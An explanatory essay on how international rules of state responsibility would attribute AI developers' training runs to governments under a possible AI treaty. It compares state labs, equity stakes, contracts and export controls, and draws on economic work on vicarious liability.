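# How rules on state responsibility for AI developers shape the way governments own and control them

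## When a company's conduct counts as the state's

State responsibility is the part of international law that determines when a state has broken an obligation to other states and what it owes them afterwards. Treaties bind states, and it is usually easy to tell whose conduct is at issue, because armies, ministries and courts belong to the state. This is harder with advanced AI, because companies build much of it, under arrangements that range from ordinary private ownership to close government direction. A treaty that limited AI development would therefore need rules on when a company's conduct counts as its state's, and on what the state owes for companies whose conduct is not its own.

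These rules could change how governments treat their AI industries. If a government is responsible for every developer it owns, it has a reason to sell its shares or appear to have sold them. If it is responsible only for developers it can be shown to direct, it has a reason to let a friendly company do what the treaty forbids the state to do. The strength of each incentive depends on what the law counts as state conduct.

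### The two conditions for a breach

International lawyers nearly always begin with the International Law Commission's *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), usually called the Articles on State Responsibility. The Commission is a body of legal experts that the United Nations set up to codify and develop international law. Lawyers widely treat the rules in the Articles as binding, although the Articles are not a treaty and the UN General Assembly only took note of them in December 2001.

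Suppose a treaty forbids its parties to train any AI model above a set amount of computing power until international auditors have examined the project. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a similar rule, under which development above a compute threshold would require rigorous oversight, with audits of the models, information security and governance practices. A network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. If a company in a member country secretly trains a model above the threshold, has the country broken the treaty?

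Under Article 2 a state commits a wrongful act when two conditions hold. There must be an act or omission that is attributable to the state, and this act or omission must breach one of the state's international obligations. The secret training run is exactly what the treaty forbids, but the treaty forbids it to states. Unless the run is attributable to the state, it is not a breach by the state, however dangerous the model may be. (The government may still have broken some other duty, for instance a duty to supervise its companies.)

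*Attribution* means legally treating the conduct of a person or company as the conduct of a state. It does not determine whether that conduct is lawful. For example, a government laboratory that trains a small model to forecast the weather acts for the state but does nothing unlawful.

Once both conditions hold, the state must stop the conduct if it is still going on and make full reparation for the injury. For an AI treaty, the rules on who may complain probably matter more than the rules on compensation. Under Article 42, every party to a treaty counts as injured if the breach radically changes the position of all the others with respect to their own further performance. One country racing ahead while the rest hold back fits that description fairly well. An injured state may then take countermeasures, which means temporarily suspending an obligation it owes to the offender, such as a trade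 concession. It must normally ask the offender to comply first and offer to negotiate, and the measure must be proportionate to the injury. It would be harder for the injured state to justify restarting its own forbidden training as a countermeasure, since it owes that restraint to the other parties as well.

### Four routes to attribution

A *trigger* is the fact that sets off attribution. Four of the triggers in the Articles matter for AI developers.

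State organs are the simplest case. Under Article 4, the conduct of any organ is an act of the state, whatever the organ's function and whether it belongs to the central government or a province. A country's own law normally determines which bodies are organs, but a government cannot use that law to disown their conduct. A police force, for example, acts for the state even if domestic law makes it independent of the executive. A defence ministry's AI laboratory is plainly an organ, so any training run it carries out is an act of the state. This is true even if the laboratory's director started the run against orders, because under Article 7 an organ that exceeds its authority or ignores its instructions still acts for the state, provided that it acts in its official capacity.

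Article 5 covers bodies that are not organs of the state but that the law empowers to exercise elements of governmental authority. Private companies can fall under it, but only for the part of their work that uses that authority. For example, a railway company with its own police force acts for the state when its officers arrest a passenger, but not when its clerks sell a ticket. Similarly, if an AI developer had a statutory power to license other developers, its licensing decisions would be acts of the state, while its own training runs would ordinarily remain private business. It is less clear whether training a very powerful model could itself count as exercising governmental authority, because Article 5 does not list governmental functions, and views on what is governmental vary with a society's history and traditions. The category is still narrow, because the law must specifically grant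 a public power, and a general permission to do business is not enough.

Article 8 is the most important rule for private developers with close ties to a government. A company's conduct is an act of the state if the company is in fact acting on the state's instructions, or under its direction or control, in carrying out that conduct. Instructions are straightforward in principle. If a ministry hires a company to train the forbidden model, the training counts as the state's act. Direction and control are more difficult, and international courts have produced more than one test of how much control is needed. The best known are "effective control" and "overall control", and funding alone satisfies neither. The state's instructions, direction or control must also relate to the specific training run, because the Article requires them "in carrying out the conduct". A generally close relationship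 between the ministry and the company is not enough.

Government laboratories and companies under contract also differ when they disobey instructions. Article 7 makes a state responsible for its organs and for bodies with governmental authority even when they exceed their instructions, but it does not extend to companies that fall under Article 8. If a contractor trains a larger model than the ministry ordered, the excess may well be the contractor's own act. This can make contracting attractive to a government that wants to keep its distance from risky work.

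Under the last route, Article 11, private conduct becomes an act of the state after the fact if, and to the extent that, the state acknowledges and adopts it as its own. The standard example is the seizure of the United States embassy in Tehran in 1979. The International Court of Justice considered that the militants did not act for Iran when they stormed the building, but that the continuing occupation became an act of the Iranian state once Iran's leaders approved it and decided to prolong it. A government would run a similar risk if it discovered a secret training run, declared it a national achievement and took over the model, though mild public approval alone would not be enough.

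### The default, and the place of ownership

Private conduct is attributable to the state only through the routes listed in the Articles. Besides those discussed above, the Articles contain a few others, for instance on organs lent by one state to another and on insurrections, which have little to do with AI companies. Unless it has made a special promise, a state is not responsible for a company's conduct merely because the company has its headquarters in the country, pays taxes there or holds a licence to operate.

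A state is not responsible for a company's conduct merely because it owns the company. According to the Berne Union's *State responsibility for acts of SOEs*, international law recognises the separate corporate personality of state-owned enterprises, so their conduct is attributable to the state only exceptionally. Even if a government holds every share in an AI developer and appoints its whole board, the company's training runs are, as a starting point, the company's own conduct.

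Ownership can matter indirectly. If the government uses its shareholder votes to make the company carry out a particular run, the company is acting under the state's direction and Article 8 applies. The shares are then a means of control and useful evidence of it, but they don't trigger Article 8 by themselves. Much the same is true of a *national AI champion*, a developer that a government owns, funds, favours or directs as its country's leading one. Some champions would meet one of the tests for some of their work, while others would meet none, even if their ties to the government are well known.

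An AI treaty could depart from these general rules, because under Article 55 the Articles do not apply where special rules of international law govern the same question. The parties could agree, for example, to attribute a company's conduct to a state that owns a majority of its shares, provides a certain level of its funding, or has the company's data centre on its territory. If the treaty does not address attribution, the Articles' closed list still applies, which is fairly lenient and does not include ownership.

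### Duties about companies

A state can also break a treaty even when a company's conduct is not attributed to it, because the state's own failure to act counts as conduct. In the Tehran case, Iran was not responsible for the militants' attack itself, but it was responsible for failing in its duty to protect the embassy. For AI, the corresponding duty would concern what a government does about the developers within its reach, and drafters can write it in two different ways.

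A *due diligence obligation* is a duty to take reasonable measures to prevent harmful conduct by others. A state breaches it by failing to make that effort, so harm alone does not prove a breach. An AI treaty might require each party to take reasonable measures to stop companies on its territory from training models above the threshold without an audit. If a government licenses large data centres, inspects them regularly and prosecutes offenders, but one company deceives the inspectors with false records and completes a forbidden run, the government has still met its obligation. It would have breached the obligation if it had employed no inspectors.

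An *obligation of result* is a duty to bring about or prevent an outcome, and a state breaches it by failing, however hard it tried. The treaty might provide that no unaudited run above the threshold may take place on a party's territory, and that the party is responsible for any that does. If the company falsified its records as before, the diligent government would be in breach, as would the one without inspectors. It would have few excuses. Article 23 excuses a state when an irresistible force or unforeseen event beyond its control makes performance materially impossible, but a state can foresee that a company might lie to its regulator. The excuse is also unavailable to a state that has assumed the risk of the situation, and a treaty could provide that its parties assume that risk.

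In practice, an obligation of result comes close to a rule that attributes every training run on a state's territory to that state, because either makes the government responsible for a run even if it tried to prevent it. The obligation of result covers only the outcome that the treaty names, while attribution may also make the government responsible for other things the company does in the course of the run, such as stealing another country's model weights, depending on how far the rule extends.

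Under Article 14, a state that must prevent an event breaches its obligation only when the event occurs. A government could therefore neglect its inspectorate for years without breaching that obligation, until a company carried out a forbidden run. That is late for a technology whose first serious failure might be very bad. Drafters can address this by adding separate duties that a state can breach before anything goes wrong, such as a duty to keep a register of large data centres or to report on inspections every year.

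### What "strict" means

The word "strict" causes much confusion in this area because it can describe opposite rules. A "strict" test of control usually means one that is hard to meet, so few companies satisfy it and the state is rarely responsible for their conduct. But someone thinking of strict liability, which requires no proof of fault, will use "strict" for a rule that makes states responsible for the conduct of many companies. "Loose" is ambiguous in the same way.

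A *broad attribution rule* counts the conduct of many developers as state conduct, while a *narrow attribution rule* does so in only a few cases. The general law in the Articles is narrow.

How broadly a treaty attributes conduct to the state is a separate choice from how much effort it requires of the state. A treaty with a narrow attribution rule could still be severe on governments if it added an obligation of result for private developers' conduct. If it instead added a due diligence obligation, a government that regulated competently would have much less to fear from a private company's misconduct.

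### Where diplomacy stands

No treaty limits the development of frontier AI, the most capable models of the day, so governments have yet to make any of these choices. One private proposal, If Anyone Builds It's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is a draft superintelligence agreement that describes many of its numerical thresholds as guesses. In September 2026, world leaders at the United Nations called for restraint in the race to superintelligence. *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, welcomed their calls for pacing and coordination but argued that the urgency required practical solutions.

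A spokesperson for China's commerce ministry said on 24 September that China and the United States had held their first dialogue on AI within their regular trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). President Xi Jinping was in Washington that week on a state visit. The leaders' summit ended without a formal AI agreement, although American officials had earlier announced plans for an incident line (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026).

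On 26 September, China and the United States confirmed that they would set up a channel for AI-related incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). On the Chinese side, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that they would also hold a dialogue on AI risks and benefits, with the next round in November. The White House calls these talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The announcements do not restrict what developers may build. An incident channel can work without a rule of attribution, because a government can pass on a warning about a company's model without accepting responsibility for the model.

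In November, before travelling to China, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue in Shenzhen would involve sharing methods for testing AI systems, as well as a direct alert channel for serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). President Donald Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should be involved in any military decision that uses AI, and that no major military operation should start without human involvement. This account, reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), is Bessent's spoken summary of the meeting, not a treaty text.

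Still, the two governments chose a subject that leaves little doubt about whose conduct is involved. Armed forces are state organs, so their decisions count as the state's under Article 4. A promise about training runs would apply mostly to companies, and the two governments would have to agree on which companies they answered for. They show little sign of being close to that. In the same interview, Bessent said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. The US Commerce Department had also just tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they also have tariffs to discuss.

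## The ways a government can own or steer an AI developer

Governments already decide how closely to tie themselves to their AI developers, although no treaty yet attaches legal consequences to that choice. They can use roughly six structures, and a single developer often fits more than one. The table lists each structure, the control it gives the government, and the most likely way for a training run to count as the state's own conduct. The entries are based on the general rules on state responsibility, which would apply under a treaty with no attribution rule of its own.

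| Structure | What the government controls | Likeliest route to attribution |
|---|---|---|
| State laboratory | Budget, staff, research programme and secrecy | Article 4, as a state organ, even if staff disobey orders |
| Majority-owned company | The board, and through it the company's strategy | Article 8, if officials direct the particular run |
| Minority stake through a fund | Often only a share of the profits, unless the shares carry votes or vetoes | Article 8, but rarely |
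| Private company tied by contracts and subsidies | The work it pays for, with some leverage over the rest | Article 8, for runs the government orders |
| Private company steered by licences and export controls | Who may use the models, and when | None from regulation alone |
| Independent company | Nothing beyond the general law | Article 11, if the government later adopts the conduct |

Article 5 could also apply to any of the companies that exercised a statutory public power.

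### State laboratories and majority-owned companies

A state laboratory gives a government the most control, because officials choose the projects, vet the staff and can keep the results secret. But the laboratory's work also counts as the state's own.

Even a government-owned or publicly funded laboratory may not automatically count as part of the state. The US Energy Department owns Los Alamos National Laboratory, for example, but a private contractor, Triad National Security, runs it and employs its scientists. If Los Alamos trained a forbidden model, a complaining state might have to show that the contractor was exercising governmental authority or following the department's instructions. This extra step would probably be easy for a weapons laboratory. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a publicly funded institute that trains the InternLM family of models, would count as a state organ only if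 Chinese law or its actual place in the Chinese state made it one.

A government that owns most of a company picks its directors and can replace them if they resist. China Telecom, which the Chinese state controls, trains its own large language models, as do state-controlled groups in the Gulf and Russia. The US government does not hold a majority stake in any AI developer, but it held about 60% of General Motors after the 2008 financial crisis and had sold its last shares by around 2013.

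The gap between control and attribution is widest for these companies. A government may be able to stop any training run with one phone call, yet the run is still the company's own conduct unless officials directed it. The best evidence of direction would be board minutes and messages from the ministry, which the company and the government hold and another state would seldom see.

### Minority stakes and the OpenAI talks

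The Trump administration has been buying into American companies at an unusual rate. A tracker by Jonathan Hillman of the Council on Foreign Relations lists 30 announced federal investments worth $26.7 billion, according to Patterson and Mallaby's *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*. The best known is in the chipmaker Intel. Forkast's *The 5% Gambit* describes it as a passive, non-voting stake of 9.9%, which the government acquired in August 2025 for $8.9 billion.

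A stake like that gives officials little formal say over what Intel does, but it gives them a reason to help the company. Patterson and Mallaby cite a New York Times report that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called the heads of other technology companies and asked them to consider Intel when they next needed chips.

Some small stakes carry much more power. A "golden share" gives its holder special rights, usually vetoes, whatever fraction of the company it represents. The US government took one in US Steel as part of approving its merger with Nippon Steel, as American Action Forum's *AI, Brought to You by the Feds* recounts. A government with a veto over training runs could stop a dangerous one. If it didn't, Article 8 would still be hard to satisfy, because failing to veto a run is not the same as directing it. A stronger complaint would be that the government had neglected a duty to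 prevent the run.

A shareholder's control over an AI developer can differ greatly from the size of its stake. OpenAI's non-profit parent, the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26% of the company, slightly less than Microsoft does. Yet a special share gives the Foundation almost complete control over who sits on the board and sole authority over safety and security decisions (Fortune, 2026). An ordinary 5% stake would give the US government hardly any control over OpenAI, whereas the special share would give it a great deal, even without a claim on the profits. A treaty that measured ownership by percentage would wrongly rank the 5% stake above the special share.

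The 5% stake is a real proposal. The news outlet NOTUS reported on 4 June 2026 that officials were considering federal stakes in leading AI companies, and President Trump confirmed this the next day (Deutscher, 2026, *US government could take stakes in major AI companies*). White House officials had been discussing the idea with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, for over a year. OpenAI would donate shares to finance a fund that could pay Americans a dividend. Industry sources expected stakes of 1% to 5% (Fortune, 2026, *Should Americans get an equity stake in AI*).

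Officials disagreed about where the shares should go. On 17 June, Mueller (2026) reported in *Trump advisers weigh structure of AI stakes* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to use them to seed Trump Accounts, which are investment accounts for children, while Lutnick preferred a type of sovereign wealth fund. They had not decided, and executives at Microsoft and Meta had responded coldly to the idea of government stakes.

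On 2 July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had suggested giving the US government a 5% stake. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company* put the value at about $42.6 billion, based on the company's March valuation. Altman wanted every leading American developer to put the same share into a fund modelled on Alaska's, which pays residents a yearly dividend from oil wealth. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government* (2026) noted that the talks were still at an early stage.

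Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed something much larger, a one-time 50% tax on the biggest AI companies, paid in stock. The Cato Institute (2026) explains that the government would use its voting shares and board seats to block decisions it thought harmful and push for those it thought beneficial. Only pushing for decisions would be likely to make the company's conduct attributable to the state under Article 8. If the government's directors stopped one training run and let another go ahead, the second would normally still be the company's own conduct.

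A stock tax can give the government less power than this. The Financial Express' *Three ways Trump could get a stake in AI firms for the US* describes a version by two law professors that would transfer shares to the government without giving it a controlling stake.

It is also doubtful that a government would steer a developer much with the votes it had. Schneier, in *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan*, points out that Norway's sovereign wealth fund owns substantial stakes in oil companies but does not seem to have made them greener, and argues that Norway's dependence on these companies has held back its own climate policy. The comparison is imperfect, because Norway also earns a lot from producing and taxing oil, and would depend on the industry even without the fund. But it suggests that a government with a large financial interest in a developer might supervise it less strictly.

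If an AI treaty used ownership as a trigger, the parties would also need to know who owned what. American records suggest this would be difficult. Fortune's *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes* (2026) reports that the Intel stake had risen in value to $42 billion by July, but that no budget document records the gain. Several departments hold the stakes, and no single law authorises them as a portfolio. Other countries would find it even harder to trace shares held through a chain of funds.

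### Contracts and subsidies

A government can also buy a developer's services without buying its shares. In July 2025, the US Defense Department announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. A contract lets the government specify the work it pays for but gives it no formal authority over the company's other projects. Still, a company that depends on government business may be reluctant to refuse a request.

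The Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic shows how strong this pressure can be. In February 2026 the department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, a critical account from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, links the government's treatment of Anthropic to the company's attempt to negotiate terms for work on classified systems. OpenAI signed its own contract for such work a day later, and the think tank believes OpenAI had taken note of how Anthropic was treated.

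Pressure of this kind would not normally make a training run an act of the state. What the government ordered matters more. Commissioning a new model is an instruction under Article 8, but buying access to a model a company has already trained is not.

Subsidies work in a similar way. A grant towards a data centre leaves the company to decide what to train there, whereas a grant that requires it to train a certain model is closer to a commission. A government that wanted to avoid responsibility would presumably prefer the first kind.

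### Licences and export controls

The strongest recent use of state power over an American developer was an export control, which involved neither shares nor a contract. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could access its two most advanced models, Mythos and Fable. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the requirement covered foreigners anywhere in the world, including those Anthropic employs in the United States.

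Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the government's letter had arrived that afternoon without specific details of the security concern. The company understood that the government had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around the model's safeguards. Anthropic considered the technique minor and said that other public models could find the same software flaws. It still disabled both models for everyone because it could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones.

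Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that Commerce has fairly regularly used such letters to require licences for exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. This one was far broader, and it departed from the department's earlier position that using software remotely, without receiving the technology or source code, is not an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada soon sued, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its authority. A senior Commerce official told Congress in July that other agencies had not reviewed the decision, but that no such review was required, according to S&P Global (2026).

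On 26 June Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign employees and certain "trusted partners" from the export controls on Mythos 5. On 30 June the Commerce Department ended the controls altogether, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*. Anthropic said that Fable 5 would be available worldwide on 1 July.

An executive order of 2 June called for a voluntary framework and said that it did not authorise mandatory licensing. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, and the administration approved a broad launch in July. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. The Center for American Progress calls the result licensing in practice. That seems a fair description of the weeks after the Anthropic letter, when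 a company could expect trouble if it ignored a request to delay a release.

Under the general law, even this much power over a company does not make a government answerable for what the company does. A company does not act for the state merely by obeying a regulation. The Commerce Department's letter, however, was an act of the United States, because the department is a state organ. If the loss of access had broken a trade agreement, another country could have based its complaint on the letter alone.

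The June controls also mainly affected who could use the models rather than how Anthropic trained them, although shutting out foreign employees would have slowed some of its research. A treaty that restricted training runs would require a government to act much earlier, by inspecting data centres or licensing the runs. This would bring officials closer to the line in Article 8. Refusing permission for a run is ordinary regulation, but privately telling a company to go ahead with a particular run could be an instruction. If the framework for these conversations is secret, other countries will struggle to tell regulation from instruction.

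Tech Policy Press' *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End* counts equity stakes, subsidies, procurement and export controls as the early steps of nationalising AI, and concludes that the process has already begun. This is a reasonable description of political influence, but it is less helpful for deciding whether a company's conduct is attributable to the state, because a company can be subject to all four and still be acting on its own behalf when it trains a model.

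### State money and private labs in China

In China, the state often invests through funds. In January 2025 it set up a national AI investment fund of about 60 billion yuan (roughly $8 billion), and many cities and provinces have their own. Zhipu, a Beijing developer that grew out of Tsinghua University, is a typical recipient. In March 2025 it raised money from state-backed investors in Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu within a few weeks, including 1 billion yuan from the Hangzhou group.

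These investments put two separate legal entities between the state and a training run. The fund is usually a company or partnership, so its conduct does not automatically count as the state's, and the developer is another separate company. When several local funds are shareholders, it may also be unclear which official, if any, is in charge. A complaining state would have to find an instruction that either passed through both entities or bypassed them.

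DeepSeek, by contrast, got its early funding from High-Flyer, a hedge fund with the same founder. So when its R1 model became famous in January 2025, DeepSeek was about as independent as a leading Chinese developer could be. Officials quickly took an interest. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that the authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's chips instead of Nvidia's, and that technical problems had forced it back to Nvidia's for training.

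If that report is right, officials tried to influence a specific training run at a company in which the state had no known shares. Encouragement is weaker than direction, and DeepSeek's return to Nvidia suggests that it had some choice. But where officials have many ways to punish a refusal, an outsider could easily mistake an order for a suggestion, or the reverse.

Regulation gives the Chinese state further influence. Since August 2023, developers offering generative AI services that could shape public opinion have had to undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms with the authorities. The state may also have a presence inside a private company, through a party cell or a special management share. A list of shareholders is therefore a poor guide to who makes a company's decisions, though this does not make every Chinese lab the arm of the government that American politicians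 sometimes suggest it is.

### A publicly backed developer in France

The French government supports Mistral AI, a leading private developer, in several ways. Bpifrance, the public investment bank, took part in its funding rounds in 2024 and 2025, though private investors supplied most of the money. The largest investor in the September 2025 round was ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, which acquired about 11% of the company. In January 2026, the armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement that gives the French military access to Mistral's models. President Emmanuel Macron has also urged people on television to download the company's chatbot.

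All this makes Mistral a fairly clear national AI champion, but very little of its work would be attributable to France. Bpifrance's investment only provides capital, and Macron's praise falls far short of adopting Mistral's conduct as the state's own. The defence agreement could lead to attribution, but only for a model the ministry ordered under it.

### Why governments choose as they do

The need for capital explains much of this public ownership, though its role differs from country to country. Public investors gave Zhipu and Mistral cash, but a donated stake in OpenAI would bring the company none, so OpenAI would have to benefit in some other way. Mallaby thinks OpenAI's finances are weak and that Altman wants to show investors before the stock market listing that the government will help the company win business. Patterson thinks OpenAI has plenty of access to capital. Fortune (2026)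 took the harsher view that a public stake in companies losing tens of billions of dollars a year amounts to a bailout.

A government that wants to keep a model's capabilities from foreign intelligence services has reason to prefer state laboratories and classified contracts. It can restrict its own laboratory to cleared citizens, whereas a commercial developer has foreign staff and customers, which is why the June letter disrupted Anthropic so badly.

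Governments also invest for industrial policy. The case for the Intel stake was that the United States depended too heavily on Taiwan for advanced chips. France similarly worries about depending on American AI. Patterson and Mallaby point out that the argument does not work well for OpenAI, because the United States already has several leading labs and could probably do without one of them.

Sanctions can strengthen or weaken a company's ties to its own government. The US Commerce Department put Zhipu on its trade blacklist in January 2025, accusing it of helping to modernise China's military, and the local state investors bought in two months later. The timing doesn't prove that one caused the other, but a company that loses access to foreign technology and investors needs its own government more. But visible state ties can also bring foreign restrictions on a company that wants to sell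 abroad, and its owners may respond by changing its structure, as the change in TikTok's ownership shows.

In the American talks, politicians cite domestic politics most often as their motive. Trump told reporters that federal stakes would be almost "a partnership with the American public", according to Axios' *Trump* (2026). Sanders wants the public to share the profits and to be able to stop harmful decisions. Both are responding to the fear that AI will make a few shareholders very rich while other people lose their jobs. Among opponents, R Street Institute's *The Siren Song of the Golden Share* argues that government ownership of important technology companies reliably leads to stagnation and cronyism. That is a strong claim, and it is too early to say whether Intel will fit the pattern.

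The form of ownership can also depend on the legal powers and money available. The government paid for the Intel stake with unspent grant money from the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidises American chipmaking, so it did not need a new appropriation. A stock tax would need the approval of a sceptical Congress. This helps explain why the administration has preferred deals with individual companies, even though legislation would make public ownership more secure.

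No government appears to have cited state responsibility as a reason for owning or selling an AI developer, or for keeping its distance from one. No ministry is known to have restructured a lab so that the lab's conduct would no longer count as the state's. In the American talks, the stated arguments concern money, national security and fairness to the public.

It would be surprising if any government had restructured an AI developer to avoid state responsibility. No treaty covers frontier training runs, and ownership alone does not make a developer's conduct attributable to the state, so selling shares would give a government little legal protection. A government that did restructure a developer to avoid responsibility would also have good reason to give another explanation.

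Without direct evidence, claims about how attribution rules would change ownership have to rest on reasoning about incentives and on experience in other industries. Even if the reasoning is right, the effect might be small, because a government deciding whether to hold $42.6 billion of OpenAI stock might give other considerations more weight than legal responsibility for the company's training runs.

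## How liability for others changes what a government controls

The law often makes employers pay for harm their employees cause. Economists have studied for decades how this affects whom employers hire, how closely they supervise them and which jobs they contract out. Governments might respond in similar ways if they were held responsible for what their AI developers do.

Posner and Sykes (2006), in *An Economic Analysis of State and Individual Responsibility under International Law*, applied this research to states. They start from the premise that only people commit harmful acts, whether for a state or a company. When a state is responsible for a soldier's crime, its citizens together bear the cost, much as a company's owners bear the cost of a careless driver. Posner and Sykes therefore treat state responsibility as a kind of *vicarious liability*, which means holding one party liable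 for another's wrong because of their relationship. They assume that leaders rationally pursue their own interests or those of their constituents, and that states obey international law at least some of the time, to protect their reputations and avoid retaliation.

### When vicarious liability makes no difference

Suppose a department store's driver injures another motorist. The law could make only the driver liable, or it could let the motorist sue the store as well, for the same sum. Posner and Sykes give three conditions under which this choice changes nothing, except perhaps the legal costs:

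- the driver can afford to pay any damages;
- the driver and the store can shift the cost between them by contract, at no expense;
- the motorist can always win a judgment against the driver and collect the money.

Under these conditions, the driver and the store will agree to split the cost in the way that suits them best. If the law makes only the driver liable, the store might promise to cover part of each claim, because the driver can't bear much risk. If the motorist sues the store instead, the store can recover the driver's agreed share. Either way, the motorist receives the same amount and the driver has the same reason to be careful.

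AI developers are unlikely to meet these conditions. The damage from a very dangerous model could exceed everything the company owns. A foreign government would also struggle to sue the company for breaking a treaty that binds only states. The home government could require the company to reimburse it for any claims, but it would recover little if the company went bankrupt. So it matters whether the state is liable too.

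When the conditions don't hold, vicarious liability can make the price of a company's products reflect the harm its employees cause, so customers buy less of whatever is dangerous to produce. It can also give the employer a reason to make its employees more careful.

### Why the ability to monitor matters

The second benefit depends on what Posner and Sykes call monitoring ability, the employer's ability to get employees to take more care. If the employer can easily see whether employees have taken a precaution, it can require the precaution and dismiss anyone who ignores it. If employees work somewhere remote and accidents sometimes happen even to careful people, the employer can do little except punish everyone who has an accident. Making the employer liable then prevents much less harm.

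This helps to explain why people are usually not liable for their independent contractors. If a plumber carelessly floods the house next door, the neighbour can normally claim from the plumber but not from the homeowner who hired them. Plumbing businesses often have enough money to pay, and most homeowners don't know what precautions a plumber should take, so making the homeowner liable might achieve little beyond adding legal costs.

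Posner and Sykes find a similar pattern in international law. It makes sense for states to be responsible for their officials, because states choose, train and discipline them, and because officials are often immune from lawsuits and could rarely pay for the harm they cause. States have much less control over private citizens, so they generally owe foreigners harmed by a citizen only access to a working legal system in which to sue that citizen.

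A government has powers over an AI developer that no homeowner has over a plumber. It can inspect data centres, withhold licences and prosecute offenders. Officials may know less about training models than the company does, but they can hire experts. The economic case for exempting a government from liability is therefore weaker for a large AI developer than for most contractors.

It also matters whether liability depends on the control a government exercised or the control it could have exercised. Posner and Sykes discuss the private contractors who supplied interrogators and linguists to the US Army at Abu Ghraib, the prison in Iraq where prisoners suffered abuse. The army found in its own investigation that it had not properly trained or monitored many of these people. Posner and Sykes see a case for holding the United States responsible if the army could have controlled them without too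 much cost or difficulty.

Posner and Sykes also approve of the 1925 *Zafiro* decision. The crew of an American supply ship had gone ashore in the Philippines and looted property after the local police had left. A state is not normally responsible for crimes that a ship's crew commits on shore leave, but the tribunal held the United States responsible. Posner and Sykes argue that the officers should have foreseen the looting and could easily have kept the crew on board.

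Article 8 is narrower, because it covers only what a government actually orders or controls. A government that could cheaply supervise a developer but decides not to would be a good candidate for liability on Posner and Sykes' reasoning, but would probably escape it under Article 8. They believe existing law largely follows their economic logic, but here it seems to depart from that logic in favour of governments that choose not to supervise.

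### Where states differ from firms

When a firm has to pay damages, its owners or directors usually lose money, so they have a reason to prevent the next accident. It is less clear who in a state has a similar reason. Voters can remove a government only at elections, and they care about many things besides breaches of international law. Posner and Sykes mention a theory that public bodies with limited budgets will try to limit their liability much as firms do, but they know of no evidence for it and call it "an optimistic conjecture".

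They are more confident that politicians will take precautions that are politically easy, because paying compensation leaves less money for projects at home, trade sanctions hurt domestic industries, and a reputation for breaking agreements makes the next one harder to negotiate. But the politically easiest precaution may not prevent the most harm. With an AI developer, changing the company's legal status might be easier than building a competent inspectorate.

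The argument about prices also works poorly for states. A company that has to pay for its accidents may raise its prices and sell less. Governments don't sell most of what they do, and political bargaining largely determines how much of it they do. Posner and Sykes doubt, for example, that responsibility for war crimes much affects whether a country goes to war, though it may lead the army to train its soldiers better. They conclude that the main case for state responsibility is that it encourages monitoring, and that this case is weak where monitoring is unlikely to happen or to work. Similarly, a government that thought its security depended on advanced AI would probably not give up a major project over a possible compensation claim, but it might supervise the project more closely.

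Damages against a company are meant to match the harm, but the consequences for a state vary widely. Under World Trade Organization rules, a state that corrects a violation within a reasonable time faces no formal penalty for the harm already done. Elsewhere, injured states may impose sanctions only loosely related to their losses. Posner and Sykes think the penalty should generally equal the harm.

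They adjust damages for cases where victims can't always trace the harm to the responsible party. If victims can trace it only half the time, damages should be doubled, so that on average the employer still pays for all the harm. This would be hard to copy in an AI treaty. Countermeasures must be proportionate to the injury, so a state that proved one breach could not easily impose double the usual sanctions to make up for another that nobody had proved.

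### When supervision produces evidence

An employer that is good at monitoring its employees may still choose not to. Arlen (1994), in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability*, pointed out that a firm that watches its employees also collects evidence against itself. If the firm is liable for every crime its employees commit, however hard it tried to stop them, looking for crimes can increase its expected penalties.

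*Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman, 1997) illustrates this with an example. If a firm doesn't monitor its employees, five of them commit a wrong, and the authorities detect each wrong with a probability of one in five, so the firm expects to pay one fine. Monitoring deters two of the five but raises the chance of detection to one in two, so the firm expects to pay one and a half fines plus the cost of monitoring. The firm is therefore better off not monitoring, and a larger fine doesn't help because it raises the expected cost in both cases.

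But if monitoring deterred four of the five employees, the firm would expect to pay only half a fine and might well choose to monitor. Strict vicarious liability can therefore encourage supervision, but only where preventing wrongs reduces the firm's expected liability by more than the extra detection increases it.

A rule based on a duty avoids this problem, because a firm that monitors properly is not liable for the wrongs that still occur, even if its monitoring produces evidence of them. If the fine in Arlen and Kraakman's example is twice the cost of monitoring, a firm that monitors pays only that cost, while a firm that doesn't expects to pay one fine.

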